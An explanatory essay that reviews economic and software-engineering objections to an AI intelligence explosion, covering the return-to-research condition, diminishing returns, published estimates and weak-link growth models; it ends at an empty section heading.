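# Economic and software-complexity objections to the intelligence explosion

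## The self-improvement loop and the condition for it to speed up

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and each generation builds a better one until their abilities far exceed those of humans. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, economists have argued over whether it could happen. Several of the main objections come from economics and software engineering. Improvements may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, the search for them uses computing power and money, and large software systems are hard to change quickly. AI could still help to improve AI even if all of this is true, so the dispute is over whether that help compounds, and how fast.

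### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The statistician Irving John Good named the intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

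Good overstates his case with "unquestionably." His premises give a sequence of machines, each better than its designer, but they don't determine how large each improvement is or how long it takes. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine needs one year to design its successor. The remaining improvements are harder to find, so the successor needs two years to design the next machine, despite being more capable, and that machine needs four. Each machine designs a better one, as Good expected, but progress slows down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, makes this criticism of Good directly, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the process becomes a bottleneck.

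The philosopher David Chalmers had already stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI that exceeds the most intelligent human from AI that exceeds that human by as much as the human exceeds a mouse. Getting from the first to the second requires what he called a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because more intelligent systems are not better designers, or because returns diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, with each machine building a better one, the gains would compound to only about 21%.

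Chalmers did not think this defeated the argument. The thesis need only hold over a limited range, since a hundred sizeable steps might be enough, and he was inclined to think that disasters, disinclination or deliberate prevention were a bigger obstacle. The philosopher David Thorstad was more critical. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper against the singularity hypothesis cites 2022 work by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. The transistor count of the best circuits rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks the intelligence of computers grew by the same factor.

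Whether self-improvement counts as speeding up depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers noted that if the argument for an intelligence explosion works on one scale, there is almost certainly another, such as a logarithmic one, on which it fails. Chess ratings are already roughly logarithmic, since a fixed gap in points corresponds to a fixed ratio in the odds of winning, so a linear rise in ratings does not necessarily count against the argument. Economists mostly avoid the problem by measuring computing power, which has natural units.

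### The parts of the loop

In the self-improvement loop, more capable AI speeds up AI research, which in turn makes AI more capable. The loop's central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, usually written *A*, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new training method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, *A* doubles. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so *A* rose 700-fold on that measure.

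Research effort, *R*, is the combined input to AI research from people, AI systems and computing power. Computing power (or "compute") has three uses in the loop. Training compute trains the final model. Experiment compute tests research ideas, most of which never reach a final model. Inference compute runs trained models, including any that work as AI researchers. A company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide them among these uses, so running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for testing their ideas.

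In the self-improvement loop, algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine how capable a model is. A more capable model adds to research effort, which improves algorithmic efficiency, and those improvements go into the next model.

Capability is hard to quantify, and two measures recur. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that both measures have flaws.

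Two terms from economics describe how strongly the parts connect. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportion, like taxis and drivers, so extra taxis add nothing without extra drivers.

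Terms for the outcome are less settled. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the usage of some thirty publications from Good onwards and found that most terms were coined once and never reused. "Recursive self-improvement" is still used, but it can mean either an AI system that designs its own successor unaided or merely a compounding rise in the productivity of AI companies. Jack Clark of Anthropic calls these the "maximalist" and "prosaic" versions. The more useful notion is self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress whose growth rate keeps rising without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration that lasts long enough to carry AI far beyond human ability, although Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.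 A software intelligence explosion is one driven by better algorithms alone, with the stock of chips fixed.

Each of these is distinct from automation. Even if AI systems did every task in AI research, the growth rate could still fall year after year.

### The law of motion

Whether it falls depends on an equation that economists first wrote for something else. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a model of how a whole economy's stock of ideas grows, and the same model, applied to AI, has become the standard starting point:

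$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

The left side is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency improves, and *c* is a constant. The two exponents carry the argument.

The exponent λ (lambda) captures the loss from duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers pursue the same ideas and get in each other's way.

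The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If research effort is constant and β is positive, growth slows as *A* rises, and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as long as the one before. At β = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so a team of fixed size that spent one year on its first doubling would spend 32 years on its eleventh.

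Growth in the real world has not collapsed like that because research effort has grown too. Efficiency grows at a steady rate when the growth of *R*, multiplied by λ, exactly offsets the growth of *A*, multiplied by β. Rearranged, *A* then grows λ/β times as fast as *R*. This ratio is the return to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

*r* is the number of doublings of algorithmic efficiency that one doubling of cumulative research effort produces. It is convenient because researchers can estimate it from history by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the research behind it grew. Estimates for different kinds of software range from below 1 to above 1.

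Now close the loop in the simplest way. AI systems do all the research, and the stock of chips never changes. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, so research effort doubles as well and *R* stays proportional to *A*. (This takes for granted that methods which make models cheaper to train also make them cheaper to run, and that running more researchers is enough, with no separate need for more experiments. Both assumptions are open to attack.) Putting *R* = *kA* into the equation gives

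$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The sign of λ − β determines whether growth speeds up or slows down. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and the loop accelerates without outside help. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Equivalently, growth speeds up only if the return to research, *r*, exceeds 1. If *r* is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and efficiency grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use a fuller condition, which multiplies *r* by two elasticities that the simple case sets to 1.

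*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the same competition with a toy model that needs no calculus. It starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third eighteen. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce doubles at each step but the work triples, so the loop slows down. Now suppose the second doubling takes three papers and the third four and a half. The steps then last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and continuing the pattern forever gives a total of eight months. Returns diminish in both versions, because each doubling takes more papers than the last. The tipping point is where the number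 of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

An older argument leaves out this competition. Chalmers quotes a 1996 version from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which computing speed doubles after every two subjective years of work. Once the workers are machines running on the computers they improve, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the whole series finishes within four years. The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which amounts to setting β to zero and makes *r* infinite. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but the assumption itself is in dispute.

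### A worked example

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed set of chips, β = 0.5, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, or equivalently 2^(β(1 − r)) times.

| Return to research (*r*) | λ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Doubling time after ten doublings | Time taken by the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
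| 1.2 | 0.6 | 6.7% shorter | 6 months | about 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | the same | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 7.2% longer | 24 months | about 14 years |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. At *r* = 1.2 the loop meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, and the doubling times shrink towards zero. In theory, efficiency would then become infinite in about 15 years (12 months divided by 0.067). Someone living through it would see a decade of progress in which each doubling took about 7% less time than the last, which is not what most people picture as an "explosion".

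The infinity comes from holding the exponents constant. Eth and Davidson expect a physical limit to what a fixed stock of hardware can do, and at that limit *r* would be zero. They see no good reason to think the limit lies just above the human level, so *r* could stay above 1 for a long stretch before reaching it. Cunningham and colleagues expect changing exponents to produce "growth spurts", in which the condition holds for a while and then stops holding.

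The return to research determines whether doubling times shrink or grow, but β also affects how fast they change. Eth and Davidson leave duplicated work out of their calculations, so λ = 1. With *r* at 1.2, β must then be 0.83 instead of 0.5. If the doubling time again starts at 12 months, it is under 4 months after ten doublings, and the whole series takes about nine years instead of 15. Forecasters who agree on *r* can therefore still disagree by years about when dramatic changes will happen.

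### Fizzling and slowness

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion make two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. Some hold that the loop will fizzle, meaning that each doubling will take longer than the last. Others hold that the loop will be slow, whether doubling times get shorter or longer.

These claims concern different parameters in the law of motion. The constant *c* multiplies every growth rate, so an obstacle that cuts *c* to a tenth makes each doubling take ten times as long. The 15 years in the example become 150, but *r* is unchanged and the loop still accelerates. To make the loop fizzle, an obstacle has to raise β, lower λ, or weaken the link between efficiency and research effort. For example, if AI researchers are short of something that better algorithms do not supply, doubling *A* might raise *R* by only 40%. That is about half a doubling on a log scale, so *r* would have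 to exceed 2 for growth to speed up.

A loop that fizzles can stay ahead of one that accelerates for years. A fizzling loop with *r* = 0.8, β = 0.5 and an initial doubling time of one month completes its first ten doublings in 14 months, while the accelerating loop in the table takes seven and a half years. The accelerating loop overtakes it after nearly fourteen years, but by then efficiency in both has risen more than a hundred billion-fold, and that much improvement may not be possible.

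Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months. They guessed that fully automating the research might cut that to a month or two, because AI researchers would so outnumber human ones. If the first doubling took one month, they calculate, a loop with *r* = 0.7 would still improve software about thirtyfold in a bit under a year, even though each doubling would take longer than the last. With *r* = 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before, so the next three would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. So even if the objection that returns to research are too low is right, software could still improve very fast for a year, but that year would not lead to a faster one.

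Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, ask how fast progress would become and how much would occur before it fizzled out. They estimate about a 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This estimate is compatible with progress fizzling out afterwards.

### Sandberg's list of bottlenecks

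The futurist Anders Sandberg drew up an early list of factors that might limit the loop's speed. At a workshop on intelligence explosions, he had noticed that some participants were confident the explosion would outrun society's ability to adapt, so that the winner would take all, while others were confident it would be slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. He asked an email list what the key limiting factor would be and suggested seven possibilities: the rate of economic growth, the availability of investment, the gathering of empirical information through experiments, software complexity, hardware demand relative to supply, bandwidth, and speed-of-light delays.

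The list appears in Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which tries to refute it item by item. The two AI researchers considered a rise from human-level intelligence to something 100 or 1,000 times greater, and argued that none of the seven items was likely to prevent it. Their answer on bandwidth and light-speed delays is fairly convincing, at least for the early stages. Signals between neurons travel so slowly, with each exchange taking about a millisecond, that a brain-like electronic machine could run perhaps a thousand times faster before either limit mattered. Their reply on software complexity was, in part, that a machine could move to faster hardware without changing its software.

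But Sandberg had asked what limits the speed, while Loosemore and Goertzel were mostly defending the claim that an explosion will happen at all. They would count even a century-long climb to the 1,000-fold level as "an explosion of sorts". Someone who objects that the process will be slow can accept that and feel that Loosemore and Goertzel have conceded the point.

Several items on the list could either slow the loop or make it fizzle. If having to check changes to a large program triples the effort each improvement takes, software complexity lowers *c*, and the loop is slower. If checking takes more and more effort as the system grows, complexity raises β, and the loop may fizzle. The need for experiments could also have either effect. A constant delay for each test slows the loop. But if research requires AI researchers and experiment compute in a fixed proportion, adding researchers without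 adding chips achieves nothing unless better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs.

Economic growth and investment affect whether the stock of chips stays fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for further research. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research together with 5% automation in other sectors leads to growth without limit within six years. A return to research below 1 on fixed chips therefore doesn't rule out a speed-up, provided that the money arrives and can be turned into more chips.

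Sandberg's list of seven ways the loop could fizzle leaves out the simplest one, that good ideas run short. That shortage, represented by β, could stop the acceleration by itself, however well AI systems replace human researchers.

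## Whether improvements to AI get harder to find

Almost everyone who argues about the self-improvement loop accepts that ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so β is above zero. They disagree about how large β is and whether the record of human research is a good guide to what machines would do.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, made a general version of this objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that science may be the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and that science isn't exploding. He claimed that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics is not moving much faster than it did in 1920, and that medicine has improved at a linear pace for decades. This steady progress takes more and more effort,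 because scientists have to train for longer as knowledge accumulates, and each covers a narrower field.

Chollet thought the same was true of self-improving systems in general, such as robots that make better robots, empires that use what they conquer to conquer more, and investors who reinvest their profits. He argued that, in practice, bottlenecks, diminishing returns and opposition from the rest of the world keep such growth linear or make it level off.

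Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet claimed that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, and Yudkowsky correctly replied that world GDP does. Investing was also an odd example for Chollet to pick, since money at a fixed rate of return grows exponentially. But exponential growth means a constant growth rate, and an intelligence explosion needs a rising one. Growth in world output has also been helped by a growing population and a growing number of researchers. GDP therefore refutes Chollet's claim about linear growth but doesn't show that a self-improvement loop can accelerate unaided.

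Chollet's evidence is no firmer. Progress in physics has no unit of measurement, so whether physics advanced as much in one half-century as in another is a matter of judgement.

Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science has progressed linearly, but he blamed the way humans organise it. He also pointed out that every new human has to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can copy what it knows. This is a good answer to the part of Chollet's argument about training. AI research seems to have a growing burden of knowledge. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, a blog post on papers from 1983 to 2023, found that the average numbers of authors and citations both rose. This evidence is fairly weak, since citations also rise when there are more papers to cite and better tools for finding them. Once an AI system has learned the literature, every copy of it has too, so this burden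 would slow AI systems doing research less than it slows humans. But copying doesn't help if the remaining ideas are themselves harder to find.

Yudkowsky also argued that human minds combine very inefficiently, probably because speech is such a slow way to connect them. His evidence was a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated through an online forum led by four chess masters. In the law of motion, this inefficiency would show up as a low λ. If AI researchers combine better than humans do, their λ is higher, and the return to research is higher than human history suggests. But Eth and Davidson expect the first fully automated AI research to involve orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones today, all working in parallel, so they may have coordination problems like the forum's.

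Yudkowsky relied most heavily on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed all the knowledge of the game that humans had built up over many generations. This is strong evidence against the idea that whatever takes a civilisation a long time must also take a machine a long time. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has fixed rules and a program can determine who won with very little computation, while testing an idea for training a better model may need an expensive experiment. The speed with which AlphaGo Zero passed human players also doesn't show how much harder each further improvement was to find.

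Yudkowsky also used a thought experiment to answer Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He suggested that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster and still had computers to work with, progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would have to run smaller experiments to avoid waiting for results. A factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings and a factor of 50 is about 5.6, so his guess implies that λ is roughly 0.57. That is more than enough to refute Chollet's claim, but at that value of λ the loop accelerates only if β is below 0.57, and the thought experiment gives no reason to think it is.

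In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its existing ability to build better minds. He complained that others had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic growth but had hardly tried to formalise Good's argument.

Part of Yudkowsky's own evidence came from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew over the last few million years, and he inferred from population genetics that the marginal returns to a larger brain must have been increasing. A large brain has biological disadvantages, so natural selection would not keep enlarging it unless the benefits outweighed them. This is a reasonable argument that more brain can bring more ability. It doesn't show that better brains are easy to design, because hominids weren't redesigning their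 own brains. The changes came from evolution, which didn't speed up as hominids became more intelligent. The evidence is therefore about how useful intelligence is rather than about β, which describes how hard the next improvement is to find.

### Falling research productivity

Economists have measured whether improvements get harder to find, a question Chollet and Yudkowsky argued mostly from examples. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results across a range of industries, products and firms. (Jones is Charles Jones, whose 1995 model supplies the law of motion.) They divided the growth rate of some output, such as the density of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it, and called the result research productivity. Research productivity stays the same if a constant number of researchers can keep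 the output growing at a constant rate, and falls if this takes more and more researchers.

Bloom and colleagues calculated the number of researchers by dividing total spending on research and development by a scientist's wage, rather than by counting people. The OECD explains that this gives the number of scientists the budget could employ if all of it went on hiring them. Spending on equipment and materials therefore counts as research effort, which matters a good deal for AI because the field spends so heavily on chips.

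Research productivity fell in nearly every area examined. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* reports that there are 23 times as many researchers as in 1930, but economic growth is no faster and may be slower. Each researcher therefore contributes at most a twenty-third as much to the growth rate.

Computer chips are the best-known case. According to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find*, the density of transistors grew by a steady 35% a year for 50 years, doubling about every two years. The industry kept up this rate only by increasing its effort exponentially. Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

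The titles of both essays deny that ideas are getting harder to find, and the measurements leave room for doubt. Research productivity is a ratio, and anything that makes researchers less effective will lower it, including duplicated work and the bureaucracy that Yudkowsky blamed. If these explain the fall, AI researchers might avoid some of it. But they are unlikely to explain the fall for chips, because firms would have to have become 18 times worse at organising research while competing in an industry where delay is costly. It's more likely that shrinking transistors became harder.

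### Why a fall in productivity is not enough

Suppose Bloom and colleagues are right, and ideas get harder to find in every field, AI included. This still doesn't tell us whether the loop will fizzle. In the law of motion, research productivity is the growth rate of efficiency divided by research effort:

$$\frac{1}{R}\cdot\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda-1}A^{-\beta}$$

If no work is duplicated, λ is 1 and the right side is *cA*^(−β), which falls as efficiency rises for any β above 0. But the loop accelerates as long as β is below 1. So if β is between 0 and 1, an intelligence explosion still happens even though research productivity falls forever, because the number of AI researchers grows faster than their productivity declines.

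Chips, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, show how large the gap between these conditions can be. In the roughly 40 years after the early 1970s, chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced almost five doublings of density, a return to research far above the threshold of 1.

If transistors had done the research themselves, so that doubling their density doubled the research effort, progress would have accelerated. With λ equal to 1 and a first doubling that took two years, each later doubling would have taken a little over 40% less time than the one before, and the whole infinite series would have ended in under five years. Physical limits would have stopped this, but the measured fall in research productivity would not have.

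The return to research seems much lower for the economy as a whole. If productivity grew by a round 1.5% a year while the number of researchers rose 23-fold in about 80 years, or roughly 4% a year, the return was about 0.4. A closed loop with that return would slow down sharply. Research productivity fell in both cases, which differ only in how large the fall was compared with the progress made. For the argument from diminishing returns to work, a sceptic therefore has to show that the return for AI software in particular is below 1.

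A return above 1 may not be enough for capability to become infinite in finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research organisation Forethought, examines what it calls the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. The law of motion treats improvement as continuous, as if each gain in efficiency took effect immediately, but someone has to build and train a new system before it can contribute. If each trip takes at least a month, for example, only finitely many fit into any finite period, so capability cannot become infinite in that time. Growth could still be faster than exponential. This is a strong objection to predictions of literally infinite capability, but it does little to show that progress would be slow or unimpressive.

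### Published estimates of the return to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research input over the same period. If efficiency grew 16-fold (four doublings) while research input quadrupled (two doublings), *r* is 2.

Researchers have applied this method to several kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), included computer chess among their cases. Eth and Davidson gave a range for AI software, and Davidson and Houlden gave a central estimate with a wider range around it. Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* separately for language models and for computer vision. The last column of the table shows what each value would mean for a closed loop on fixed chips, with λ set to 1.

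| Software | Estimated *r* | Estimate by | Each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Erdil and colleagues | 15% longer |
| AI software | 1 to 4 | Eth and Davidson | the same, to 41% shorter |
| AI software | 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) | Davidson and Houlden | 11% shorter (range 2.8 times as long, to 39% shorter) |
| Language models | 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill | 28% shorter |
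| Computer vision | 1.26 | Ho and Whitfill | 13% shorter |

Most of these values are above 1, and Tadepalli (2026) uses 1.07 in an analysis of research tasks that AI cannot do. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that progress would accelerate. But several are close enough to 1 that a modest error would reverse the conclusion, and Davidson and Houlden's range includes both a loop that stalls almost immediately and one that accelerates sharply.

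Chess is the only entry with a central value below 1. This estimate deserves some weight because strength at chess is unusually easy to measure. But a chess engine is a single program with one narrow purpose, while AI developers can change their training methods, their data and the design of their models. It would be surprising if chess engines and AI had the same return.

All the estimates share a more basic problem. Efficiency and research input have both grown roughly exponentially, so decades of data may provide little more than two growth rates. Many other things changed over the same years, especially the supply of computing power. Progress could also have increased research input, since rapid progress in AI attracts people into the field. If some of these people had not yet contributed to the progress, measured research input overstates the effort behind it, and the estimate of *r*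 is too low. Errors in measuring efficiency can bias the estimate in either direction.

### The rate of algorithmic progress

Half of the calculation is how fast algorithms improve, which depends heavily on what one measures. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields. OpenAI found that the computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. Its rougher analyses of other systems gave doubling times of four and six months for translation, four months for Go and 25 days for the video game Dota. Those analyses covered shorter periods, when researchers may have been finding the easiest improvements in a new line of research.

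Algorithms outside AI have a more discouraging history. In a survey of many families of algorithms, also cited by Eth and Davidson, close to half had essentially not improved over several decades when applied to large datasets. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years on average, and another quarter doubled in less than a year. AI has so far been in one of the faster-improving groups. If a completely different kind of AI replaced current methods, we would have less reason to expect such fast improvement to continue.

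For language models, Eth and Davidson start from an Epoch AI estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. The 95% confidence interval is five to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, which fits the Epoch AI estimate well.

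At the other extreme, an informal analysis found that the amount of text a model could read or write for a dollar, at a fixed level of performance, had doubled every 3.6 months since November 2021, or grown tenfold each year. But prices can also fall because chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits, not only because algorithms improve. Eth and Davidson think software accounts for the great majority of the fall, but they still consider tenfold a year too high and settle on a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year.

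Eth and Davidson think the Epoch AI figure is too low because it leaves out improvements developers make after a model's main training. Fine-tuning a model, prompting it well, or connecting it to tools can help as much as a large increase in training compute. They cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often matched a fivefold increase, and occasionally a hundredfold one, though only in particular domains. Efficiency figures also miss software that lets models do something new. Techniques that turned a text predictor into a helpful assistant made it far more useful, but there is no obvious earlier system to compare it with on compute. Both omissions suggest that *r* is higher than the efficiency data imply.

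One reason for caution is that efficiency is usually measured against a fixed and fairly low level of performance. GPT-2 was very weak by the standards of 2026, so halving the cost of matching it may be less useful than halving the cost of the best current model. Ho and Whitfill also point out that how much an algorithmic improvement helps can depend on the scale at which developers use it.

### Counting only staff

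Eth and Davidson measure research input, the other half of the calculation, by the number of human researchers in the field. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than this number has grown, so they estimate a return above 1. But if computing power is also an important input and grew faster than the workforce, counting only researchers understates the growth in research input. Eth and Davidson would then be attributing some of the progress that came from more chips to researchers, and their estimate of *r* would be too high.

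Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers doubles every year and the computing power they use for research quadruples. If research input depends only on the number of researchers, it doubles once a year. If it depends equally on researchers and computing power, so that it is the square root of their product, it doubles one and a half times a year.

Counting computing power also raises the threshold for *r* from 1 to 2 because, with a fixed stock of chips, each doubling of efficiency raises this combined effort by only half a doubling.

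| Efficiency doubles every | Growth in efficiency per year | *r* if only staff count (must exceed 1) | *r* if staff and computing power count equally (must exceed 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.2 |

The loop accelerates at all of these rates if only staff are counted. If computing power is counted too, it accelerates only at the fastest rate, which Eth and Davidson consider too high. The same history of AI progress therefore supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether computing power is counted. Eth and Davidson argue that better algorithms may also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would bring the threshold back down towards 1. But an estimate of *r* from staff numbers alone cannot show whether this happens.

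Bloom and colleagues' method would avoid the narrow headcount because it starts with the whole research budget. But it then divides that budget by wages, which converts every dollar spent on chips into a fraction of a scientist, although chips have become much more powerful per dollar and scientists have not. The method can therefore understate the growth in computing power, even though it captures more of the input than a headcount does.

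### Garicano and Imas on research spending

In the post *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which they think makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The blogger Noah Smith summarises their post in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

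This extends the finding of Bloom and colleagues to AI itself, which is useful because evidence from crops or medicines might not have carried over. It counts against the old argument in which every doubling takes the same amount of work. But believers in an intelligence explosion also expect the required effort to rise, and whether the loop would accelerate depends on how fast it rises. If *r* is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more research effort than the last. If *r* is 1, it takes twice as much, and if *r* is 0.5, it takes four times as much.

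Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort. When AI companies compete for the same few researchers, salaries rise, and a company can spend more on research without getting more of it done. The dollars needed for a given amount of progress would then rise faster than the work needed. Bloom and colleagues correct for this by dividing spending by wages, although a general measure of scientists' pay would miss a salary boom confined to AI. In a closed loop, where AI systems do the research, the amount of work is the relevant measure, because those systems don't bid up their own salaries.

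The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing side, thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI systems have recently excelled, where persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields lead to many easy discoveries. He adds that an automated researcher, working around the clock at perhaps ten times human speed, would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

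The extra work makes the loop faster without changing *r*. Patel's point about low-hanging fruit is more of a challenge to the historical estimates. Those estimates describe what human researchers found, and a different kind of researcher might find good ideas that humans missed. If there is only one stock of such ideas, AI will use it up and new ideas will become harder to find again. The return to research would rise permanently only if each generation of AI opened up a new stock large enough to offset the ideas already taken.

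## Research tasks that AI cannot do

Estimates of *r* treat research effort as a single quantity that people and AI systems both add to. This implies that enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one, which Tadepalli (2026) finds implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his example, the assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI system would too.

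If research includes tasks that AI can't do, running more copies of the AI doesn't help with them. People have to do those tasks, and the time this takes may limit how fast the rest of the research can go.

### Weak links

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones brought this objection into the economics of AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They treated production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Total output therefore stays finite even with an infinite amount of work on some tasks, because the neglected tasks, which economists call weak links, limit it. As the machines' tasks get cheap, the human tasks take up a growing share of costs, and overall growth falls towards the rate at which people improve. They still thought explosive growth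 was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones has since put numbers on the argument with Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output is multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

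Software is about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, as the paper assumes, making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by a little under a fifth at the paper's preferred σ of 0.3. At σ = 0.75 GDP would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. Some of them would presumably move to tasks that machines can't do, which would make the gain larger.

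Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines take over tasks in both research and production, so automation leads to more ideas and ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links have gone.

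Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Different expectations about timing also contribute. Bayesian Investor's blog reply to Jones, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come much earlier.

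These models cover a whole economy, where the work left to people includes running a kindergarten class and rewiring old buildings. AI research needs neither, so it could have fewer weak links, but they could also be harder to automate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

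### The ceiling on research capacity

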